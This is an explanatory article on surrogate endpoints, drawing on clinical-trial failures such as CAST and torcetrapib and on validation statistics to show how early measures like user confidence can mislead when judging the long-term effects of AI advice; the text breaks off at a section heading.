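# Surrogate endpoints for the long-term consequences of following AI advice

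## What a surrogate endpoint is and why AI advice calls for one

A surrogate endpoint is an early measure that researchers use in place of a later outcome they care about more. A trial of a treatment for high blood pressure may record blood pressure after two months, because counting the strokes and heart failure that doctors hope to prevent would take years and far more patients. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials, depending on the disease area and the definition, use a surrogate as their main outcome. Economists face the same problem with training programmes and schooling, which cost money now and pay off much later, if at all.

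People now ask chatbots about their health, careers and relationships, and following the advice can have long-term consequences. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice, and *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) found that British users trust AI for advice on a range of topics.

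An AI assistant might advise people on whether to leave their job and retrain. Retraining brings fees and lost pay in the first year, and any reward comes later, so the outcomes that matter are earnings and life satisfaction after five years. But the only data available are from the first three months: whether people liked the conversation, how confident they feel about their plans, and whether they have enrolled on a course. At that point, wise and foolish decisions to retrain look much alike, because both leave people with a tuition bill and a smaller income.

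### The basic terms

The *target outcome* is the late result one cares about, here earnings and life satisfaction after five years. The *surrogate* is an early measure used in its place, such as confidence at three months. The *treatment* is whatever a trial compares, such as a drug or a training programme. Here it might be access to the assistant, or one version of the assistant against another.

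A *treatment effect* is the average difference in an outcome that the treatment causes. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant, so researchers compare groups. But people who seek out an assistant differ from people who don't, and may be more ambitious or more desperate. Randomisation addresses this by assigning access by chance. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in savings, skill and temperament, and also in traits nobody measured. Any later difference between them then comes from the treatment or from luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck could plausibly produce.

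A *confounder* influences both the surrogate and the target outcome, which makes them move together even if neither causes the other. Savings are a likely one, because a person with a year's pay in the bank feels more confident about retraining and is also more likely to finish the course.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate

An invented example shows how much confounding can mislead an analyst. Suppose half the people who face this decision start out with savings and in-demand skills, and will be earning £40,000 in five years' time. The other half will be earning £28,000, and the assistant's advice doesn't change either figure.

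Without the assistant, 80% of well-placed people and 20% of badly placed people feel confident at three months. Confident people go on to earn £37,600 on average and unconfident people £30,400, a difference of £7,200. In these data, confidence predicts earnings.

If everyone is then given a warm and encouraging assistant, the share of people who are confident rises to 90% among the well placed and 50% among the badly placed, and from 50% to 70% overall. An analyst who assumed that confidence caused the £7,200 lead would multiply it by the 20-percentage-point increase and forecast a gain of £1,440 per person. But average earnings are £34,000 with or without the assistant. Among people who used the assistant, the confident still earn more on average (£35,700 against £30,000), so checking the correlation again in that group would not expose the mistake.

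The *individual-level association* is how well a person's surrogate value predicts that person's target outcome. The *trial-level association* is how well, across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target outcome. The table adds three more invented trials, each of a different assistant, to the one just described (trial A).

| Trial | Earnings lead of confident over unconfident people, without the assistant | Effect of the assistant on the share who feel confident | Forecast effect on average earnings | Actual effect on average earnings |
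|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £7,200 | +20 points | +£1,440 | £0 |
| B | £7,000 | +5 points | +£350 | −£300 |
| C | £7,400 | +10 points | +£740 | +£1,200 |
| D | £6,800 | +25 points | +£1,700 | +£300 |

Confident people earn about £7,000 more in every trial, so the individual-level association is strong. But the assistants that raised confidence most were not the ones that raised earnings most. Across the four trials, the correlation between the effect on confidence and the effect on earnings is exactly zero, so confidence would be useless for choosing among these assistants.

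A single trial supplies only one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the final outcome, however many people take part. A trial with ten million users of one assistant could estimate the individual-level association very precisely but would leave the trial-level association unknown. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) points out that any series of patients can show whether a surrogate predicts a patient's outcome, but the trial-level question needs a pooled analysis of several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome.

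Real trials have produced this pattern. Some patients with operable breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If no invasive tumour is then found in the removed tissue, doctors call this a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had relapse, progression or death at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across the trials, the drugs' effects on complete response accounted for about 3% of the variation in their effects on that later outcome, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25%. Critics of the analysis have replied that 12 trials are few and that the treatments and tumour types were mixed. Those criticisms are fair, and the interval is wide, but the association among individual patients still isn't evidence about treatment effects.

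Both associations can also be strong. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer (tumours with too much of a particular growth receptor), disease-free survival and overall survival had a correlation of 0.90 in individual patients. After the analysts excluded one outlying trial, the drugs' effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival.

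A surrogate can mislead even when it correlates perfectly with the outcome, as Baker and Kramer (2003) show in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* with a graph of two straight lines. In the retraining example, suppose that a person's later earnings are exactly £5,000 times their confidence on a ten-point scale without the assistant, and exactly £7,000 times with it. The correlation within each group is perfect. If average confidence is 6 without the assistant and 5 with it, average earnings are £30,000 without and £35,000 with, so confidence falls while earnings rise. A candid assistant could plausibly do this by talking people out of groundless hopes, so that each remaining point of confidence goes with higher earnings. Confidence would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect on earnings if the two lines had coincided, a requirement that statisticians have turned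 into formal conditions. It would also have done so if earlier studies had let someone predict both lines accurately, which Baker and Kramer consider rare.

The two associations can also differ for reasons other than confounding. A treatment can affect the target outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, an assistant might leave people confident but also steer them into an expensive loan whose cost starts to hurt them in the third year. People also react to the surrogate itself, which Buyse and colleagues regard as arguably the most important reason for the gap in cancer trials. Doctors may give stronger therapy after surgery to patients whose tumour has not disappeared, and the extra therapy can make up for a weaker first drug. *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* adds that the survival advantage of complete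 responders, measured in patients treated between 2012 and 2021, may not stay the same size now that such follow-on treatment exists. Similarly, someone who feels unsure after talking to the assistant may see a careers adviser, in which case low confidence at three months would lead to a better decision.

### Being offered advice, following it, and getting a different assistant

"Did the advice help?" can refer to three comparisons, which may give different results. The first is between people who had access to the assistant and people who did not, whatever either group then did. The second is between the results of following the advice and the results of ignoring it. The third is between people who used different versions of the assistant. A trial can directly measure the effects of access and version because researchers can randomise both, but people choose for themselves whether to follow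 the advice.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, who work mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains all three comparisons. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal problem to do with health, careers or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers found no difference in well-being between the groups (−0.02 on a combined score, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). This result measures the effect of being offered a conversation about a personal problem instead of a casual one. It doesn't quite compare advice with no advice, because 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following something the chatbot had suggested.

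Among the people who discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the same score. The gap was larger, at 0.17, for suggestions about hobbies, so the 0.11 gap alone doesn't show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be both more inclined to take advice and more likely to feel better anyway. Acting on almost any suggestion may also do people some good. We can't separate these explanations using the trial's data, because nobody randomised who followed the suggestions.

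The same problem appeared in medicine in the Coronary Drug Project, which began in the 1960s and tested several drugs on men who had survived a heart attack. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* compares the group assigned to clofibrate, one of the drugs, with the placebo group, and reports that roughly a third of the men took less than 80% of their pills. Men who took their pills faithfully had much better odds of being alive after five years, even on placebo. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, put the original gap among placebo takers at 10.9 percentage points. Assignment to clofibrate made almost no difference to five-year mortality (20.0% against 20.9% on placebo). The placebo presumably saved nobody, so the gap reflects other differences between the men who took their pills and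 those who didn't. One earlier study reviewed in *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* linked adherence to better outcomes for road and workplace accidents.

In 1980, analysts adjusted for many known risk factors but could not remove the gap, and some concluded that no adjustment ever would. Murray and Hernán later reanalyzed the data with newer methods, using 39 characteristics recorded at the start and updating most of them at visits every four months. An initial re-analysis shrank the gap to 2.5 points. Most of their later estimates are close to zero, though the intervals around them are wide, reaching up to about 13 points on either side. Researchers can therefore sometimes use people's own choices to estimate the effect of following advice. This requires very detailed records of what drove those choices, far more than three months of chat logs and a satisfaction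 score provide.

Another option is to randomise the advice and use the result to estimate the effect of acting on it. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, did this with a website where undecided people flipped a virtual coin. Of 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 concerned quitting a job and 1,203 going back to school. On important decisions like these, about 56% of respondents had followed the toss after two months, according to the working-paper version (Levitt, 2016). Half would have matched it by chance, so people assigned to make a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to make one than people assigned not to. Those assigned to make a change were also happier six months later.

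The effect of the change is the effect of the toss divided by the share of people the toss moved to act. If the instruction to change had raised average happiness by 0.12 points (an invented figure) and had moved 12 people in 100 to act, then the change raised those people's happiness by one point on average. This result applies only to people whom the coin swayed, and it holds only if the toss affected happiness in no other way than through the decision. That second condition is plausible for a coin but much less plausible for an assistant, since a long conversation can comfort or worry people whatever they go on to do.

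Developers routinely need to compare versions of an assistant. Luettgau and colleagues gave half of the advice-seekers a chatbot that had access to their personal details. These participants followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up, by 0.05. They were still no better off than the people who had chatted about hobbies, so one version can outperform another even when neither is better than a conversation about hobbies. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a separate longitudinal study of personalisation. Differences between versions will often be as small as those Luettgau and colleagues found, so a surrogate has to track the target outcome closely enough that a difference of a few points in the early measure indicates a difference in that outcome. Evidence that it does so for access to an assistant doesn't automatically apply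 to a choice between two assistants.

### What it costs to wait

The alternative is to wait five years and measure the target outcome. For a drug, this is slow but sensible. In the HER2-positive trials, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, compared with about six for 20% to relapse or die. A company that waited 13 years would still learn about the same molecule it began testing.

Developers replace their models within months, which is too soon to learn the long-term consequences of the models' advice. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024, and their paper appeared eighteen months later, in November 2025, with a follow-up of two to three weeks. Someone who took that model's advice in its first month and retrained for a new job will reach the five-year mark in May 2029. By then the model will be long retired, and the result will come too late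 to inform any decision about whether to deploy it. In the meantime, people will have consulted its successors without knowing whether this kind of advice does any good.

Long studies also lose participants. Levitt collected 13,935 completed surveys two months after the coin toss and 8,159 after six months. If people whose plans went badly are more likely to drop out, the late outcome is biased too.

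Using a surrogate to avoid a long wait also has drawbacks. Manyara and colleagues note that trials built around surrogates tend to be smaller and shorter, so they provide less evidence about harms. This matters for career advice because many of the harms one would want to know about take years to appear. Of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as the main outcome, only 37 discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

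A five-year study of a model that has since been retired can still show how people's answers at three months related to their lives at five years, and whether the versions that did better early on also did better later. If those relations hold for newer assistants, researchers could use a single early measure, or several combined into a surrogate index, to judge an assistant while people are still using it.

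## Drugs that improved the surrogate and did not help the patient

Doctors have several times adopted a drug because it improved a measurement, then learned from a large trial that it did not help patients or killed some of them. In each case, researchers had a plausible biological explanation of why the measurement mattered, but no one yet has a comparable explanation for a user's confidence three months after talking to an assistant.

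Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, sort such failures by the causal route that went wrong. The retraining example can illustrate each route:

- **The surrogate is not on the path to the outcome.** Confidence that merely reflects a person's savings is an example.
- **The surrogate covers only one of several paths.** An assistant gets more people to enrol on a course but can't change how many local employers are hiring, so a forecast based on enrolment is too high.
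- **The treatment works along a path the surrogate misses.** An assistant helps someone negotiate a pay rise in their current job, which never appears in enrolment figures.
- **The treatment acts outside the disease process.** The expensive loan that hurts people in the third year has nothing to do with whether retraining suits them.

Fleming and DeMets think that a drug's unintended effects outside the disease process are usually the most plausible explanation for these failures. They admit they can only speculate about individual cases, because even in hindsight nobody fully understands the disease or the drug.

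### Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and the left ventricle may then contract before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats worried doctors because they pump too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Heart attack survivors with these extra beats died at about four times the rate of those without. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively.

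US regulators had approved both drugs for serious arrhythmias, and doctors expected them to save lives in milder cases too. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these two drugs or a third, moricizine, according to Fleming and DeMets. No trial had shown that the drugs prevented deaths.

*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the trial (CAST) tested this. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors whose arrhythmias caused few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of the three drugs. Patients continued only if a drug reduced their extra beats by at least 80%. The investigators then randomly assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo.

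Of the first 2,309 recruits, 1,727 (75%) responded well enough to continue, so everyone who went on to receive an active drug had already shown the improvement in the surrogate that was supposed to protect them.

*Preliminary report* (1989) gave the results for encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking either drug had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking placebo (3.0%), or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 against 9. After late reports, the final count of deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests was 63 against 26. Statisticians call this pattern a surrogate paradox, because the surrogate improved and was correlated with survival among patients, yet the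 treatment still killed people.

The most likely explanation is that the drugs acted outside the disease process by provoking fatal rhythms in damaged hearts. But deaths and arrests from other cardiac causes were also higher, with 17 in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group. The extra beats may also have been partly a sign of a badly scarred heart rather than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would have done little good even with a harmless drug. CAST couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Doctors would not have noticed the danger from ordinary side effects, because fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups.

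Few patients had received moricizine because it suppressed the extra beats less well, and its early results were slightly favourable. The investigators kept testing it but changed the design so that some patients took a placebo from the start. In the first trial, everyone had taken an active drug during the opening phase, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused any deaths in that phase. In the second trial, 17 patients on moricizine had died suddenly within two weeks, against 3 on placebo.

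A small trial of another antiarrhythmic, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate can look better because patients have died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. When the researchers checked for severe arrhythmias in the sixth week, they could examine only 24 patients on lorcainide and 34 on placebo. They found severe arrhythmias in 2 of the lorcainide patients and 13 of the placebo patients, and concluded that lorcainide was effective. Dropout could make the results of a three-month survey of an assistant's users look better in the same way.

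### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

HDL cholesterol is often called "good cholesterol" because people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. LDL cholesterol is the "bad" kind. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles, so a drug that blocks CETP should raise HDL and lower LDL. This seemed to be confirmed in 1990, when researchers in Japan described people with no detectable CETP for genetic reasons, who had very high HDL and somewhat low LDL.

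Torcetrapib, made by Pfizer, was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large trial with clinical outcomes. The trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*).

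The investigators planned to follow patients for 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days because too many people on torcetrapib were dying. There were 93 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 1.58 (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events were also more common with torcetrapib, affecting 6.2% of patients compared with 5.0%.

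Torcetrapib had effects outside the disease process. It raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. But the rise in blood pressure alone doesn't explain the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose most died less often than the others (0.9% versus 1.5%). Deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in potassium and bicarbonate, which fits a hormonal effect. These comparisons group patients by how they responded to the drug, so they have the same weakness as comparing people who followed advice with people who didn't. Barter and colleagues did not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

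Large trials tested three more CETP inhibitors, and their results help separate the drug's faults from the surrogate's. The figures come from *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019).

| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL or non-HDL cholesterol | Major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | LDL −25% | 25% more (interval: 9% to 44% more) |
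| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | about +25% | LDL unchanged | 4% more (7% fewer to 16% more) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | LDL −37% | 1% more (8% fewer to 11% more) |
| Anacetrapib | about 30,000 | about doubled | non-HDL −17 mg/dl | 9% fewer |

Dalcetrapib provides the cleanest test of HDL because it raised HDL without changing LDL and barely affected blood pressure, but it did not help patients. In genetic studies, variants of the CETP gene that raise HDL without reducing the number of LDL-type particles also don't lower the risk of heart disease. HDL cholesterol therefore doesn't seem to be on the causal path to heart disease, at least when a drug raises it by blocking CETP.

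The LDL measurement seems to have overstated evacetrapib's effect. Measured LDL fell by 37%, but apolipoprotein B, a protein attached to each LDL particle, fell by only 19%. Armitage and colleagues think the true fall in LDL was also about 19%, which might have produced 9% fewer events. The evacetrapib trial also ended after 28 months, while the anacetrapib trial ran for four years, so a benefit may have had less time to appear.

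*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects can't fully explain torcetrapib's failure, because they would have had to cancel a large expected benefit before causing any extra deaths. The paper mistakes the 25% rise in cardiovascular events for a rise in deaths and adds percentages that should not simply be added. But the dalcetrapib result supports its conclusion that raising HDL did not bring the expected benefit. Torcetrapib probably failed both because HDL was not on the causal path to cardiovascular events and because the drug did separate harm.

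### Blood sugar, bone density and tumour growth

Doctors who treat type 2 diabetes monitor HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. People with higher HbA1c have more heart disease, so lowering it towards normal seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. The ACCORD trial randomly assigned patients at high cardiovascular risk to treatment aimed at either a near-normal HbA1c or a more conventional level. Patients in the near-normal group reached a lower HbA1c, but more of them died, so the investigators ended that treatment early, in 2008.

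Nobody has established why. Patients needed more drugs to reach the lower target and had more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, so the treatment may have harmed them in ways separate from the disease. Blood sugar is also only one of several contributors to heart attacks, along with blood pressure and cholesterol. ACCORD compared two targets, each pursued with a mixture of drugs, so it can't show which drug or combination caused the harm.

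The explanation is clearer for sodium fluoride, which doctors once gave to women with osteoporosis because it stimulates bone growth. Fleming and DeMets describe a four-year trial by Riggs and colleagues of 202 women who had already had spinal fractures. Fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 136 and 24 on placebo. Riggs and colleagues concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but also more brittle, and a density scan does not measure brittleness.

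Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it lengthened progression-free survival. Trials didn't show that women who took it lived longer, and the agency later withdrew that approval.

This doesn't prove that bevacizumab had no effect on survival. Patients can live a long time and receive other treatments after their tumour starts growing again, which makes a modest gain hard to detect. If there was no gain, the likely reasons are that tumour growth during treatment is only part of what leads to death and that the drug's side effects caused harm. Some patients may value extra time before their disease worsens, even if they don't live longer.

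Tumours shrank substantially in 23% of bowel cancer patients given leucovorin with the drug fluorouracil, compared with 11% of those given fluorouracil alone. In a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients, survival was nearly identical (a relative risk of 0.97). Fleming and DeMets suggest that few tumours disappeared completely, that the shrinkage often didn't last, and that the toxic treatment may have shortened some lives.

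A surrogate can also make a good treatment look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells engulf microbes but can't kill them. Researchers hoped interferon gamma would restore this ability. They first planned a short trial that would measure only whether the cells killed bacteria, then redesigned it to last long enough to count infections. Interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so it must have worked in a way the surrogate didn't measure.

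### What researchers could have known beforehand

Some evidence against the antiarrhythmic drugs existed before CAST began. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in patients with heart disease. But a pilot study of encainide, flecainide and moricizine had found good suppression of arrhythmias and no major toxicity, and these results were far more reassuring than they should have been. The pilot study's opening phase, like the first phase of CAST, had no placebo group.

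The investigators were confident enough to design CAST with a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit. The independent board that monitored the trial asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm. In September 1988, it saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, without being told which group was taking the drugs. The board chose not to find out, because there had been so few deaths and the trial was meant to study long-term use. DeMets and Friedman note that reports still arriving from the clinics would have changed the count to 10 against 22, so a decision to stop then would have relied on a difference that soon shrank. Seven months later, the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

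The sponsorship-bias paper also discusses a different reading by the philosopher Holman, who argues that drug companies' financial interests badly distorted the evidence doctors relied on. If he is right, CAST is better evidence of the influence of those who supplied the evidence than of the weakness of biological reasoning. The same concern applies to AI advice, since developers hold most of the data on how people use their assistants and profit when the early measures look good.

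There were also warning signs about torcetrapib. *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (Medical Xpress, 2007) reported that smaller trials had already shown a rise in blood pressure. In 2000, a study of about 10,000 Danes had found that two CETP gene variants raised HDL but were not linked to the risk of heart disease. Later genetic studies were mixed, so this one could reasonably have seemed inconclusive. Two imaging trials found that torcetrapib did not slow the thickening of artery walls, but they ran alongside ILLUMINATE and were published after it had closed.

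A different set of early measures might have caught the harm. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) applied a nine-protein risk score, developed in earlier work to predict heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and death, to stored blood samples from 494 ILLUMINATE patients. After three months, the estimated risk had risen by about 1.1 percentage points in the torcetrapib group relative to the comparison group, while HDL and LDL were both improving. This is encouraging, but the analysis came more than ten years after the trial, and several of the researchers worked for Pfizer or for SomaLogic, the company that ran the initial analyses. A result from one harmful drug also doesn't show how often the score would wrongly flag a safe one.

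Researchers had reasons for doubt in both cases, but they could not have predicted from those reasons that the death rate would be 2.5 times as high in one case and 58% higher in the other. They knew about the unwanted effects and judged that the benefit they expected from improving the surrogate would outweigh them.

### Whether a harmful drug discredits the surrogate

Defenders of surrogates reply that a drug's failure is evidence about that drug, not about the surrogate. Torcetrapib lowered LDL and increased deaths, but that was no reason to abandon LDL, since simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and cut deaths by 30% in a trial of Scandinavian heart patients. *Obicetrapib* describes how researchers returned to CETP inhibitors, torcetrapib's drug class, after attributing the deaths to torcetrapib's own side effects. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* similarly argues that doctors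 have applied CAST's result too broadly, to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial never studied.

The reply is right about what one trial can prove, but it is weaker when a surrogate has failed with several drugs. Suppressing arrhythmias did not help patients who took encainide or flecainide, or later those who took moricizine. Fleming and DeMets add two older drugs. In six pooled trials, quinidine raised the share of patients who still had a normal rhythm after a year from 25% to 50%, but deaths rose from 0.8% to 2.9%. Lidocaine reduced dangerous fast rhythms by a third but increased deaths by a third. After that many failures, much of the problem is the surrogate itself.

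Cholesterol's reliability as a surrogate also depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials in which diets, hormones and older drugs lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, much as the surrogate would suggest, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. An analyst who defined success as fewer heart deaths would have called the surrogate reliable. For advice about retraining, the equivalent mistake would be to check a surrogate only against earnings and overlook debt or a broken marriage.

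The defenders argue that torcetrapib's harm is little evidence against other ways of lowering LDL. If so, the success of statins was equally little evidence that torcetrapib would help patients, because torcetrapib raised aldosterone as well as changing cholesterol. Fleming and DeMets therefore recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a large trial, and measuring the clinical outcome in that trial unless the surrogate has been rigorously validated. A developer who replaces an assistant with a newly trained model faces a similar problem. Data from the old model's users may show that confidence at three months predicted later earnings, but the new model may affect people in ways the old one never did.

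## Testing a surrogate within one trial

Suppose a developer runs one randomised trial of an assistant and records people's confidence at three months and their earnings five years later. Statisticians can then test whether confidence would have correctly predicted the assistant's effect on earnings. They have several methods, but a surrogate can pass any of them and still mislead later.

### Prentice's definition and criteria

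Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the definition that later work builds on. An early measure counts as a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment has no effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment has no effect on the target outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the target outcome, and let P(T | Z) be the distribution of T among people who received a given treatment. The definition then reads:

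P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) points out that a measure is a surrogate only for a particular treatment, because Z appears in the definition. The exception is a surrogate that determines the target outcome exactly.

Prentice's definition leads to four criteria that researchers can check with data:

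1. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T). The treatment affects the target outcome.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate predicts the target outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the target outcome.

The fourth criterion matters most. If it holds, a treatment can change the target outcome only by changing how many people have each surrogate value, so a treatment that doesn't affect the surrogate can't affect the target outcome.

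The reverse is guaranteed only when the surrogate has two possible values. With three or more, changes can cancel out. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with an artificial data set in which 20% of patients with a low surrogate value, 50% with a middle value and 80% with a high value have the later event. The treatment changes the shares of patients with low, middle and high values from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, but 56% of patients in each group still have the later event. Similarly, an assistant could make some people very confident and others very doubtful without changing average earnings.

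### Why a non-significant result doesn't validate a surrogate

Buyse and Molenberghs apply the criteria to a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that causes gradual loss of sight. The drug turned out to be harmful. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, which happened to 54% of patients on interferon and 37% on placebo. The target outcome was losing at least three lines by one year, which happened to 54% of patients on interferon and 38% on placebo.

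The first three criteria were met. Interferon had a statistically significant effect on both outcomes, and patients who had lost two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three lines by one year. For the fourth criterion, the analysts compared patients with the same result at six months. Among these patients, the odds of losing three lines by one year were 1.44 times as high on interferon as on placebo, but not significantly so (p = 0.34). A researcher who took the lack of significance as proof that no treatment effect remained would declare the surrogate valid.

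But a p-value of 0.34 means only that chance could easily produce a gap this large if the drug had no remaining effect. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.0 for the adjusted ratio of 1.44. The data are therefore compatible with no remaining effect, and also with one larger than the drug's whole estimated effect, which was a ratio of 1.93 before adjustment.

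This gives researchers a perverse incentive to run small trials, which are less likely to detect a remaining effect and so make the fourth criterion easier to pass. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the criteria can rule out a poor surrogate, given enough data, but can never establish that a surrogate is good. A huge trial would probably detect a trivial remaining effect for almost any realistic surrogate, so researchers would still have to decide how large an effect is too large.

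### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin took up that question in 1992 by estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for. Let β be the treatment's effect on the target outcome and β_S its effect after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is:

PE = (β − β_S) / β = 1 − β_S / β

If an assistant raises earnings by £1,000 on average, but by only £400 when analysts compare people with equal confidence, confidence explains 60% of the effect. Freedman and his colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the confidence interval for this share exceeded a threshold such as 50% or 75%.

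In the eye trial, early sight loss explained 45% of the drug's effect, with an interval from −30% to 435%. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that the same results in 1,900 patients would have narrowed the interval to between 22% and 75%. That would have been enough to show that the surrogate was probably incomplete.

A proportion can't normally be negative or exceed 100%, but this one can. For continuous outcomes, if the surrogate has the same relation to the target outcome in both treatment groups, the formula becomes:

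PE = γ × α / β

Here α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and γ is the difference in the target outcome associated with a one-unit difference in the surrogate among people on the same treatment. γ × α need not lie between zero and β. The following examples use three of the invented assistants from the first section and assume that confident people's earnings lead was the same with and without the assistant. In trial C, the forecast gain was £740 and the actual gain was £1,200, so confidence "explains" 62%. In trial D, the forecast gain was £1,700 and the actual gain was £300, which gives 567%. In trial B, a forecast gain of £350 and an actual loss of £300 give −117%. A value above 100% means that adjusting for the surrogate reversed the direction of the estimated effect, and a negative value means that adjusting made the effect larger.

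The estimate is usually imprecise because it divides by β, the effect on the late outcome, which most trials measure poorly. If β could plausibly be close to zero, the ratio could take almost any value. MacCormick and colleagues report that the intervals are wide unless β is more than four times its standard error, about twice what ordinary statistical significance requires. Buyse and Molenberghs observe that researchers who could easily estimate β that precisely would not need a surrogate.

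A second analysis of the eye trial used the number of letters patients could read. Sight at six months explained 65% of the effect on sight at one year, but the interval ran from −22% to 151%. The correlation between the two measurements, after adjusting for treatment, was 0.75 (interval 0.69 to 0.82). Data from the 190 patients thus gave a good estimate of the individual-level association but almost no information about how much of the drug's effect the surrogate captured.

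Buyse and Molenberghs proposed reporting that association separately, along with the *relative effect*, β / α, which converts an effect on the surrogate into a forecast for the target outcome. In their first analysis of the eye trial, the relative effect was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. Even a precise estimate would be based on only one treatment. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, say that validation needs several trials.

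Researchers still use the proportion explained. In *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025) estimate it for a blood marker of prostate cancer. They write that researchers typically accept a surrogate that explains more than 80% of the treatment effect, though no agreed threshold exists. Their method splits that effect into a part that passes through the marker and a part that doesn't. This requires assuming that the patient characteristics and statistical terms in the model capture all the confounding between the marker and the later outcome.

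### How adjusting for the surrogate creates bias

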